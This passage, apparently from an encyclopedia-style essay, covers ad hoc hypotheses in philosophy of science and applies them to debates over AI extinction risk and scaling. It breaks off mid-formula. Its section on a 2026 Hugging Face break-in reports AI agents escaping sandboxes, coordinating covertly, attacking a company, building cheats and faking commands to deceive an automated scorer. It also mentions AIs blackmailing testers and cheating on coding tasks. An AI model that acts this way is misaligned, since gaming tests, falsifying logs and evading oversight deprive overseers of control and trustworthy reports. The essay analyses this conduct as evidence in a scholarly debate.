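# Ad hoc hypotheses and the charge of "epicycles" in disputes over AI risk and scaling

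## When saving a theory from a failed prediction is legitimate

An ad hoc hypothesis is an assumption that someone adds to a theory to save it from a failed prediction, and that makes no new testable prediction. The Latin phrase means "for this", as in for this one difficulty. Critics often call such a rescue "adding epicycles", after the small circles, carried on larger ones, that ancient astronomers used to model the motion of the planets. In disputes over artificial intelligence, critics have made this charge against people who argue that AI is likely to kill everyone, people who expect larger models to bring general intelligence, and sceptics of deep learning such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

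Scientists routinely change an assumption after a prediction fails, so the charge of "epicycles" has to mean more than that. Philosophers of science have long debated what more it means, usually starting from an argument that the French physicist Pierre Duhem made in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906).

### Duhem and Quine

Duhem's point is that nobody tests a physical theory by itself. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation do not, on their own, yield a position for Mars tonight. An astronomer also needs the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies involved, as Alan Musgrave and Charles Pigden explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), and must further assume that the telescope works and that nothing unknown is pulling on the planet. These are auxiliary assumptions: side assumptions that a theory needs before it yields a testable prediction.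 Write T for the theory, A for an auxiliary assumption and P for the prediction. Then:

- If T and A are both true, P is true.
- P is false.
- So T is false, or A is false, or both are.

A failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one. Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's 1850 finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air. The particle theory of light, as Newton's followers had developed it, implied the opposite. Physicists considered the particle theory refuted, but Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted only the whole set of assumptions behind the calculation, and that someone might still keep the idea that light consists of particles by changing another assumption. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this problem "holist underdetermination".

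In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point about physics to everything anyone believes, including mathematics and logic. He argued that a person can keep any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, for instance by pleading hallucination or amending the laws of logic. He added the converse, that no statement is immune to revision. Laudan gives the bluntest version of the first claim in *Demystifying Underdetermination*: a scientist who wishes to can hold on to any theory "come what may".

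Perhaps a scientist can always save a theory from a failed prediction, but that doesn't settle when it is reasonable to do so. Someone who blames hallucination every time a measurement contradicts their theory breaks no rule of logic, but nobody has to take them seriously.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Two episodes in Newtonian astronomy show how alike a good repair and a bad one can look on the day someone proposes them.

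By the 1840s Uranus had drifted from the path astronomers had calculated for it. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's laws and dropped the assumption that the known bodies were the only ones pulling on Uranus. Each worked out where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle searched for it from the Berlin observatory at Le Verrier's request and found Neptune within about a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

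Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction. The point of the orbit nearest the Sun, the perihelion, moves forward over time. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this movement, but in 1859 Le Verrier reported an unexplained remainder of 38 arcseconds a century (the modern figure is 43). He again proposed unseen matter, this time a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing the planet, which was named Vulcan, but no sighting held up, and searches during solar eclipses found nothing. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

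Neptune and Vulcan were both legitimate hypotheses when Le Verrier proposed them. He used the same reasoning for each, and both gave a position where observers could look for the planet. We know only in hindsight that Vulcan does not exist, and that does not make the hypothesis ad hoc. It would have become ad hoc if its defenders had answered each failed search by making the planet a little smaller or darker, without proposing a new way to detect it.

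### Popper's rule

The philosopher Karl Popper made this a rule in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). An auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it leaves the whole system at least as testable as before, and preferably more so. Scientists may respond to a failed prediction by changing or replacing the theory or by altering an auxiliary assumption, but, as *Karl Popper* summarises the view, each response must aim at new predictions that could turn out false. Popper had in mind the British eclipse observations of 1919, which checked whether the Sun's gravity bends starlight as much as Einstein had calculated. In a passage quoted in *Heads I win, tails you lose?*, he emphasised the risk that the theory would have been refuted if the effect had been absent. He contrasted this with psychological theories that could be made to fit almost any human behaviour.

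The rule is hard to apply, and Popper himself misapplied it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium then supposed to carry light. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving bodies shrink along their direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect. Popper cited this as an example of a bad auxiliary hypothesis, one with no testable consequences. But it implied that an apparatus with arms of unequal length should still have shown an effect as the Earth's speed changed, and Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had run that experiment in 1932 and found none. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed this out in 1959, and Popper conceded the point in a footnote, adding that ad hoc-ness must come in degrees. Since Popper missed a test that physicists had already carried out, people who call a hypothesis ad hoc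 in an argument should probably do so with some care.

### Lakatos's research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who worked with Popper, thought Popper's standard was right but should be applied to a series of theories rather than a single one. Every major theory, including Newton's, has known failures from the start, so Lakatos judged the direction in which the series was moving. He called such a series a research programme. It has a hard core of claims that its supporters will not give up, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust to shield the core from refutation.

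His best illustration is an invented case from an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). A small planet strays from its Newtonian path. A physicist suggests that an unseen planet is disturbing it, and an astronomer spends three years building a telescope big enough to look, but finds nothing. The physicist then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, and wins a grant for a satellite to measure the cloud. The satellite finds no cloud, so the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. A second satellite finds no field. Nobody concludes at any stage that Newton was wrong. Either someone proposes a further hypothesis or the episode is forgotten in old journals.

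Each of the physicist's suggestions predicted something that nobody had observed, and confirming any one of them would have been a triumph. Lakatos based his standard on this kind of prediction. He called a programme progressive if its repairs predict new facts and some of those predictions are confirmed, and degenerating if its repairs only explain failures that everyone already knows about. Every repair has to add something new to test, but confirmation need only come "every now and then". His example of degeneration was Marxism, whose followers, he said, had explained the Berlin rising of 1953, Budapest in 1956 and Prague in 1968, each after the event.

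Lakatos at first called a predicted fact "new" only if nobody yet knew it and no rival theory predicted it. Einstein would then get no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, which seems absurd, because astronomers had known about it for decades. Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's proposal that a known fact still counts if nobody devised the core of the theory to explain it. A prediction is therefore novel if it concerns something that was not used in building the theory and that rival theories do not lead one to expect. Mercury's orbit qualifies because Einstein had been working on other problems when he developed the equations that gave the 43 arcseconds.

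Lakatos also denied that failures alone are ever enough to eliminate a programme. In his account, Mercury's orbit was one unsolved difficulty among many for Newton's theory, and became a refutation only when a rival explained it better. It is less clear whether he thought people should therefore stay with a degenerating programme when they have nothing better. Musgrave and Pigden, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubt it, because he seemed content for people to give up Marxism without a replacement.

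### Recoveries, and Feyerabend's objection

An ad hoc repair can also be correct. In Niels Bohr's old quantum theory, the predicted frequencies of light from two-atom molecules depended on (m+1)² − m², where m is a whole number labelling the molecule's state of rotation. The observations disagreed, so Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m+1). This fitted the data, but they had no good reason for it at the time, and Lakatos called it "sadly ad hoc". A few years later, wave mechanics displaced Bohr's theory, and m(m+1) followed from the new theory's basic equations.

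Whole research programmes can also recover. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers (taking hydrogen as one). Chlorine's weight is about 35.5, which Prout's supporters blamed on impure samples. The anomalies remained after they improved their purification methods, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas declared the idea unfounded. But the supporters had been nearly right about impurity. Chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms with the same chemistry but different weights, close to 35 and 37, which chemical purification could not have separated. Lakatos liked this case, but a later recovery went against a judgment he had encouraged. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn documented large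 rises in IQ from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

Lakatos allowed for such recoveries, and his friend Paul Feyerabend thought that this allowance destroyed Lakatos's theory. In the volume that Lakatos and Musgrave edited, Feyerabend argued that a standard that permits waiting has practical force only with a time limit, because what looks like decline may be the start of a long advance. But any limit is arbitrary: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" A limit will also condemn some programmes that were about to recover, which was Lakatos's own complaint against Popper.

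Lakatos answered that he was appraising research programmes, not giving advice. In his view, people may keep working in a degenerating programme if they admit that its predictions have failed or that it is making no new ones. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that may call people criminals but can never arrest them. Musgrave and Pigden consider the dilemma unresolved.

Lakatos's standard does look badly damaged as a guide to whom to fund or what to work on. But an accusation of adding epicycles only concerns how a theory's defenders have behaved so far, so it can be fair today even if the theory recovers in ten years. Despite the objection, defenders still have a duty to admit failures, and outsiders can check whether they do.

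### Meehl on track records

In a 1990 paper, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked when a theory is worth repairing. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary that shares the paper's title, quotes his answer that repairs are rational when the theory already has "money in the bank". By this he meant a record of successful predictions that would have been very unlikely to come true if the theory were false. In Meehl's weather example, a prediction that it will rain next April is uninformative. Correctly predicting the five days on which it will rain is interesting, and a theory that also correctly predicts the amount of rain on each day is hard to dismiss.

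A near miss can also count in a theory's favor if the prediction was narrow. Suppose a quantity can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. One theory predicts that it will be above zero, another that it will fall between 0.1 and 0.3, and the measurement is 0.4. The second theory failed, but its prediction covered only a tenth of the range and missed by a twentieth of it, while the prediction that passed covered half the range. *Appraising and Amending Theories* interprets Meehl as preferring the theory that failed.

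This explains why astronomers were right to be patient about Mercury. By 1859 Newton's theory had more than a century and a half of precise successes behind it, including the prediction of Neptune's position. For the same reason, pointing out that Newton's theory had anomalies too is a poor defence of a young theory, which has no comparable record.

Meehl also worried about researchers who apply a repair only where the prediction failed, which he called "gerrymandering". If a researcher uses an extra factor to explain a failure in one group of people, that factor should have consequences in the other groups too, including those where the prediction succeeded.

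### What epicycles did

Seen from the Earth, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but every couple of years it stops, goes backwards for some weeks, and then resumes. A planet moving steadily on one circle around the Earth could not do this. Greek astronomers therefore put the planet on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger one, the deferent. With the Earth at the origin and positions written as complex numbers, the planet is at

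z(t) = R·e^(iωt) + r·e^(iΩt)

where R and r are the radii of the large and small circles and ω and Ω are their speeds of rotation. When the planet is on the near side of the epicycle its two motions oppose each other, and if rΩ is larger than Rω it appears to go backwards. It is also closest to the Earth at that moment, which fits the fact that Mars is brightest when it reverses. Claudius Ptolemy, whose *Almagest* of about 150 CE became the standard work, moved the centre of the large circle away from the Earth and added the equant, an off-centre point from which the epicycle's motion looks uniform.

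The mathematics of epicycles sets no limit on the number of circles. Each circle added on top of the last adds another term of the same form to the sum that gives the planet's position. Such a sum is now called a Fourier series, and with enough terms it can approximate any continuous, repeating path as closely as desired. Each circle has three adjustable numbers (a size, a speed and a starting angle), so an astronomer who may always add another can fit even a planet that moves in a square. N. R. Hanson described this flexibility in "The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy" (1960). The charge of "epicycles" has force because a method that can fit every possible path gives no reason to expect one path over another.

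The accusation is mostly wrong as history. In the popular story, medieval astronomers kept adding circles until their system collapsed and Copernicus replaced it. The historian Owen Gingerich recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, the standard planetary tables of the later Middle Ages, and found that they were based on Ptolemy's simple scheme, with essentially one epicycle per planet. Because the circles were fixed in advance, the scheme gave definite positions for years ahead, and those could be wrong. Copernicus also used epicycles freely. He disliked the equant and replaced it with small circles, and an early sketch of his system ends with a total of thirty-four circles. Lakatos quotes the historian J. L. E. Dreyer's verdict that the Copernican system was "still bristling with auxiliary circles".

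Copernicus removed a coincidence from Ptolemy's system, in which the motions of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn on their epicycles are all synchronized with the Sun's, though nothing in the system explains why. If the Earth goes round the Sun, each of those epicycles reflects the Earth's yearly motion, and the planets appear to loop backward whenever the faster-moving Earth overtakes them.

### A worked example

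We can use probability to estimate roughly how the blame for a failed prediction divides between a theory and its auxiliary assumptions. The philosopher Jon Dorling treated Duhem's problem this way in 1979. As a simple example, suppose that theory T starts with a probability of 0.8 and an independent auxiliary assumption A with 0.5. The prediction cannot fail if both are true, and otherwise it fails with probability 0.5.

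| Case | Probability before | Probability that the case holds and the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.4 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| T false, A true | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| T false, A false | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to 0.30, so after a failure the probability of T is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, and that of A is 0.05/0.30, or 0.17. The failure lowers the probability of the auxiliary more than that of the theory. A defender who says "I still believe the theory; the side assumption was probably wrong" is reasoning correctly, provided they also admit that they believe the theory somewhat less than before.

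If two more predictions fail, each with a new auxiliary at 0.5 to blame, the probability of T falls from 0.8 to 0.67 after the first failure, 0.5 after the second and 0.33 after the third. Each failure halves the odds on T, which start at 4 to 1 and end at 1 to 2. After the third failure the newest auxiliary is also at 0.33, so there is no longer any reason to suspect it more than the theory. A defender who judges each excuse separately and resets T to 0.8 every time is making an arithmetic mistake, even if each excuse sounds as good as the last.

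The result depends heavily on how probable people thought A was beforehand. In general, a failure multiplies the odds on T by one minus the probability of A. If T starts at 0.8, a single failure lowers it only to 0.78 when separate evidence had already cut the probability of A to 0.1, but to 0.29 when that evidence had raised it to 0.9. The evidence has the same effect whether it arrives before or after the failure. An independent check can therefore restore most of the probability a theory lost, as the sighting of Neptune did for Newton's theory, or reduce it much further, as the empty searches for Vulcan should have done.

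The numbers are invented and real auxiliaries are seldom independent of one another, but the example shows where many quarrels about epicycles come from. A defender who always thought A shaky and a critic who always thought it solid can both reason correctly from the same failure and end up at 0.78 and 0.29, respectively. After the failure, it is also very easy for a defender who had trusted A to misremember having doubted it all along.

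### Four questions

Four questions about a disputed repair follow from these arguments.

1. **What was written beforehand?** A dated text in which the theory's defenders already treated the auxiliary assumption as doubtful is evidence that they are not inventing the doubt now. A dated text in which they relied on it counts against them.
2. **What else does the repair predict?** This is the test that Popper and Lakatos share. A planet that disturbs Uranus must also be somewhere in the sky, and Meehl would add that the repair has to hold for the theory's successes as well as for its failures.
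3. **Did anyone check it independently?** The evidence has to come from somewhere other than the failure that the repair explains. A repair can pass the previous question and fail this one, as Vulcan did.
4. **How many repairs came before it?** One costs a well-supported theory little. The cost of several accumulates, and how much of it a theory can bear depends on the risky predictions that it got right earlier.

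## The charge against arguments that AI will cause human extinction

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is also its thesis. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They make much of their case in parables, and Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, complained of premises "that aren't fully explained". Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out much the same argument as a list of claims, with Yudkowsky and Soares among the co-authors. Written as premises, it goes roughly like this:

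1. AI can become far more capable than any human, in science and strategy as well as in board games.
2. An AI that capable will pursue goals.
3. Developers who use anything like today's training methods cannot choose those goals, and the goals that emerge will almost certainly conflict with human survival.
4. The AI would win that conflict, and would kill everyone as a side effect of getting what it wants.
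5. Developers get one try. They can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work on an AI that could.

In Lakatos's terms, these premises are the hard core. They imply nothing about today's chatbots without auxiliary assumptions about how closely a chatbot resembles the later AI, whether a weak AI with the wrong goals would reveal those goals, and which abilities arrive first. The speed of progress is also an auxiliary, by Yudkowsky and Soares's own account. They compare AIs to dragons that somebody hopes to enslave, and argue that how quickly the dragons grew hardly matters once they are grown.

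### "Functionally unfalsifiable"

Two months after the book came out, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accused Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could disprove. The three run Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI agents, and they open the essay by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They have a stake in Yudkowsky and Soares being wrong, but that doesn't affect whether the theory is testable.

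Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, and say that a theory without any is "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not demand evidence from an existing superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and that when the evidence arrived, the two said it had been compatible with their views all along.

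The essay's second complaint is that the theory would "most naturally predict" that people catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. This seems to contradict the first complaint, because a theory that predicts nothing cannot have a failed prediction. But the two complaints are consistent if Yudkowsky and Soares responded to the failed prediction by retreating to a version of the theory that predicts nothing, which would be an ad hoc rescue of the kind Popper objected to.

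They discount friendly chatbots because companies train a model until it says friendly things, so its friendly words are little evidence of what drives it. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since poisoners also hand out food. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies through millions of adjustments, and we know a good deal about coworkers from other sources.

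The discount predates the chatbots. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that behaves well while it is weak, because bad behaviour would get it shut down, and turns on its makers once it is strong. This defence therefore does well on the first of the four questions, what was written beforehand, but badly on the second, what else the repair predicts. If good and bad goals both produce a friendly chatbot, years of friendly chatbots are not evidence for either.

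Barnett and colleagues also attack the third premise directly. Yudkowsky and Soares support it with an analogy to evolution, which selected people for having children and produced a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could act only on genes, which hold very little of what a brain learns, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, and argue that someone raised in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will condemn it too. This is a real argument against the premise, and it predicts that training data will be a good guide to behaviour. But the example is less reassuring than they intend, because medieval Europe condemned usury and its merchants became very good at writing contracts that charged interest under another name.

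### Did the hard part move?

The best-documented case of an alleged ad hoc rescue concerns value specification, the problem of stating what humans want in a form a machine can use. Getting the machine to pursue what humans want is a separate problem.

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be far from its centre. The building explodes and hurls her body into the air. You also wanted her alive and unburned, along with many other things you would never think to list. Soares made a similar point in a 2017 talk, using the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey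 cares about.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Unlike the broom, it usually did what people meant, including things they had not spelled out, and it gave sensible answers to most moral questions.

Later that year Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued that this counted against MIRI. He agreed that nobody at MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. But he said MIRI had presented two problems as hard: producing an explicit function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI to care about that function. He argued that GPT-4 was close to being such a function, because anyone could ask it which outcomes were good. He concluded that the first problem had turned out easier than MIRI had said, and that its researchers should become somewhat more optimistic.

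Yudkowsky replied in the discussion below the essay. He wrote that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans approve of, and that the difference between predicting a preference and having it was central to everything he said on the subject. He argued that the complexity of wishes mattered because a complicated target is harder to get into an AI's preferences than a simple one. In his view, a good predictive model of human values helps with that only as much as smooth ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

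A defender of MIRI's view argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs, because an AI that holds them does worse at its tasks, while an AI with the wrong preferences can do just as well on everything its trainers measure. A critic answered that trainers decide what to measure, so they can penalise bad conduct as directly as mistakes in chemistry. That seems right as long as the trainers can recognise bad conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares's fifth premise is about an AI whose bad conduct the trainers can no longer recognise, or recognise too late.

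Barnett protested, with some justification, that Yudkowsky had answered a claim he never made. Barnett accepted another participant's summary of his position, which was that a programmer could now point an AI at roughly human values with a very short instruction, "call GPT and ask it what's good". The reply was that "phone a random person and ask" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. That reply somewhat understates the change, since a language model, unlike a stranger on the telephone, can be part of the AI that makes the decision, with all of its context.

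The dated texts support parts of both accounts. MIRI's technical agenda, co-written by Soares and published in 2017, calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. The same passage warns that an AI clever enough to work out those intentions might not adopt them, just as people who understand why evolution made sex pleasurable still use contraception. MIRI had therefore distinguished between understanding and caring before GPT-4 appeared. The agenda also proposes that AIs learn values from examples, as programs learn to recognise cats, which is close to what happened.

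But Yudkowsky's further claim that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about getting values into an AI's preferences is too strong. In the 2017 talk, Soares said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the AI's choices to the result, and he treated both as hard.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, made the clearest concession. He acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does so early, before it could match humans at science. He also thought in retrospect that MIRI should have been more explicit about the problem of making an AI adopt the intended goal. Yudkowsky allowed that language models were a small reason for hope, but considered the opacity of deep learning a much larger reason for pessimism. Years earlier he had praised another writer's remark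 that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The remark could still prove right if it is read as a forecast that AI will be able to control Earth's destiny within a few decades of understanding English.

An auxiliary assumption about the order in which abilities would appear failed, but the theory's hard core survived without anyone adding a new assumption to save it. This should make the theory slightly less probable. Barnett's 2023 version of the charge fits the texts well. The 2025 version, that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpreted their old claims or had always been too vague to be wrong, claims more than this case supports.

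### Endpoints and paths

Defenders of the extinction argument often answer that they can predict the outcome without predicting the path to it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents losing control of superhuman AI as the "one easy call" in a field where forecasting is otherwise very difficult. Yudkowsky has long used the example of chess. When a beginner plays a strong chess engine, anyone can predict who will win, but nobody who plays worse than the engine can predict its moves. Similarly, no physicist can say when a given atom of iodine-131 will decay, but its half-life is eight days, so only about one atom in a thousand will be left after 80 days.

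Both examples show that an endpoint can be predictable when the details are not. They are less helpful as a defence against the charge of untestability, because in each case the confidence comes from earlier tests. Chess engines have beaten people in many thousands of games. Physicists measured the half-life of the iodine by watching it decay, and under the same law, half should be left after eight days and a quarter after sixteen. A physicist who found three quarters left on day 16 would abandon the prediction for day 80.

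An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can use the same orbit to predict where it will appear in the sky next Tuesday. If it isn't there, the impact is in doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares's critics want a similar near-term prediction that could test the argument that AI will cause human extinction.

Commenters on a reprint of the essay by Barnett and colleagues replied that there may be no test of the argument for extinction, because the dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems. They added that a sound argument from premises is still a reason to believe its conclusion. Masley (2026), in *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, grants that nobody can clearly test the main claims now, but notes that people still have to forecast whether there will be a war with China, which is untestable in the same way. This comparison supports taking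 the danger seriously but does little to support near-certainty, especially since people who forecast wars have past wars to learn from.

A theory that predicts nothing about today's AI also can't gain support from today's AI, yet Yudkowsky and Soares claim such support in an online appendix. They list cases including an AI that blackmailed people in a test, another that cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", and they write that these look just like what their "alien drives" theory predicts. Suppose the chance of catching a widely used AI in serious misbehaviour this year is *p* if the theory is true and *q* if it is false. Catching one multiplies the odds on the theory by *p*/*q*, and catching none multiplies them by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, catching one raises the odds by half, and catching none cuts them to a quarter of what they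 were. So if misbehaviour counts in favour of the theory, good behaviour has to count against it, at least a little. The appendix therefore answers the charge of unfalsifiability, but Yudkowsky and Soares can't use it and also treat friendly chatbots as no evidence.

Some people who share their worry do commit themselves in advance. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own published scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that the online community most worried about AI should reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. Fixing a date beforehand at least answers Feyerabend's question about how long to wait, although Valentine admits to having no precise definition of "much as it did".

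### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' actions in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI redacted their report, but they state that, apart from what they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

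OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a software package repository. Cotra (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board in under a week. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the investigation that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task in the test. But they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had found each answer as intended, so they began large projects to fool it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most of them to learn more about how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while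 running another.

These agents evidently knew what the test's designers wanted, or they would have had no reason to disguise what they were doing. This is a fairly direct example of understanding without caring, in a system built after the 2023 argument, and it counts as independent evidence for the distinction Yudkowsky insisted on.

It is weaker evidence for his third premise. If OpenAI's training rewarded high scores, one would expect agents that pursue high scores by any means, and Barnett and colleagues could say that the developers got what they trained for. On that reading, the mistake was to reward the wrong thing, as with the broom and the cauldron, except that these agents understand that nobody wanted the result.

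Cotra describes agents that agreed to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something about the scorer, and several of these volunteers ended their runs early. This finding doesn't fit so easily, because an agent that cared only about its own score would not do that.

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the incident was "exactly what has been predicted", even more so than he had thought possible. Cotra's account suggests that the predictions were less exact. She had argued for years that ordinary training could lead to an AI takeover, yet she lists five things about the attack that she had got badly wrong before she investigated it. She had expected a few separate escapes and a theft of answer keys, but not the scale, the messaging, the sacrifices or the attempts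 to falsify logs. The theory led people to expect AIs that evade oversight in pursuit of unwanted aims, and such AIs appeared, but it did not enable one of its best-informed sympathisers to predict what they would do.

### An audit of the old predictions

After the break-in, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI until 2015, tried to find out how much the early writers on AI risk had foreseen. He gave Anthropic's model Claude four documents from before 2015 and asked how prescient each one seemed and which of its claims were most clearly false. He then told Claude to criticize its own findings and correct any problems.

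| Document | Claude's assessment, as Muehlhauser summarised it |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk (drafted 2006) | Problem mostly right, technology mostly wrong |
| Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) | Some of the drives have appeared, in AIs unlike those he expected |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (drafted 2013) | Problem mostly right, technology mostly wrong |
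| A 2013 conversation among Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and three others | Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient |

The method is weak. Muehlhauser chose the documents, did not check the assessments, and took part in the 2013 conversation. Dario Amodei, who now runs the company that makes Claude, also took part. The model had information about how events turned out, which makes it easy to count a vague sentence as a correct prediction. A better audit would include predictions by people who had dismissed the risk and hide who made each prediction.

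Still, the misses are informative because they went against the writers Muehlhauser had worked with, and they match what Bensinger conceded about language. The most interesting hit is Omohundro's. He argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable AI reason to acquire resources and protect itself from interference, because both help with nearly everything. He could not have fitted this to the behaviour of language models, and people who thought of AI as a passive tool had no reason to expect it. It therefore deserves some credit as a novel prediction, but less as a prediction about 2026, since by then everyone in the field, including Barnett and colleagues, knew that models cheat on tests.

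### Alien drives and human drives

Barnett and colleagues dismissed the appendix's list of misbehaving AIs by saying that every item on it was "distinctly human, not alien". They pointed out that Hitler was a real person and that people cheat and blackmail one another. They called the list better evidence for a "human drives" theory.

The Hugging Face agents' behavior gives that reading some new support. Cotra writes that they pressured one another into sacrifices "in a very human way", and they were eager to help their peers. But Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, called the agents' communication and selflessness the most frightening part of the incident in his newsletter *Import AI 471*, and wrote that he had become much more worried about humans losing a conflict with machines.

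The "human drives" theory is hard to refute because humans have done nearly everything. If blackmail, antisemitism, cheating and self-sacrifice all confirm it, their opposites would have confirmed it too. Barnett and colleagues also introduced it to explain cases that were already known. By the standard they apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, it is ad hoc. "Alien drives" has the same defect, because a theory on which an AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict" is compatible with any strange behaviour.

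Barnett and colleagues make their version testable by claiming that the bad behaviour is rare, as it is among people. The break-in seems to be evidence against this. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board (58%) joined the attack, and it's hard to imagine that share of ordinary office workers helping to hack another company because of a test. But the 1,200 had already chosen to use an illicit message board, so they were not a random sample. They also read one another's messages and ran on closely related models, so their decisions to join were far from independent.

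It may not matter much which label prevails. A commenter on the 2025 essay called the question of alienness a red herring, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous. The third premise requires only that an AI's goals conflict with human survival. The agents at Hugging Face had goals that conflicted with their instructions, which is far from killing everyone. But Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full takeover.

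Yudkowsky has not changed his conclusion. In an August 2026 debate with the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, published by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, he said he expected that current human institutions would be unable to align superhuman AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement. A month later, in a post marking the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) featured the break-in prominently in their account of the year.

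The critics' 2025 essay had named this kind of cheating, along with flattery of users, among the most plausible future risks from AI, so the incident is consistent with their view. It is a stronger challenge to their claim that developers make AI safer by releasing it, finding problems and patching them, as they say happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If this claim is right, the share of agent runs that involve attacks or tampering should fall with each generation of models, even as the number of runs grows. A falling share would count against Yudkowsky and Soares, provided investigators could show that the agents had not just become better at faking their transcripts.

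## The charge against predictions that scaling will produce general intelligence

People who expect larger AI models to become generally intelligent start from measurements that critics can check. These measurements support scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's prediction error to its size, training data and computing power. The scaling hypothesis is the much bolder claim that increasing all three is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence, and it could be false even if a scaling law holds perfectly.

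### What a scaling law predicts

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

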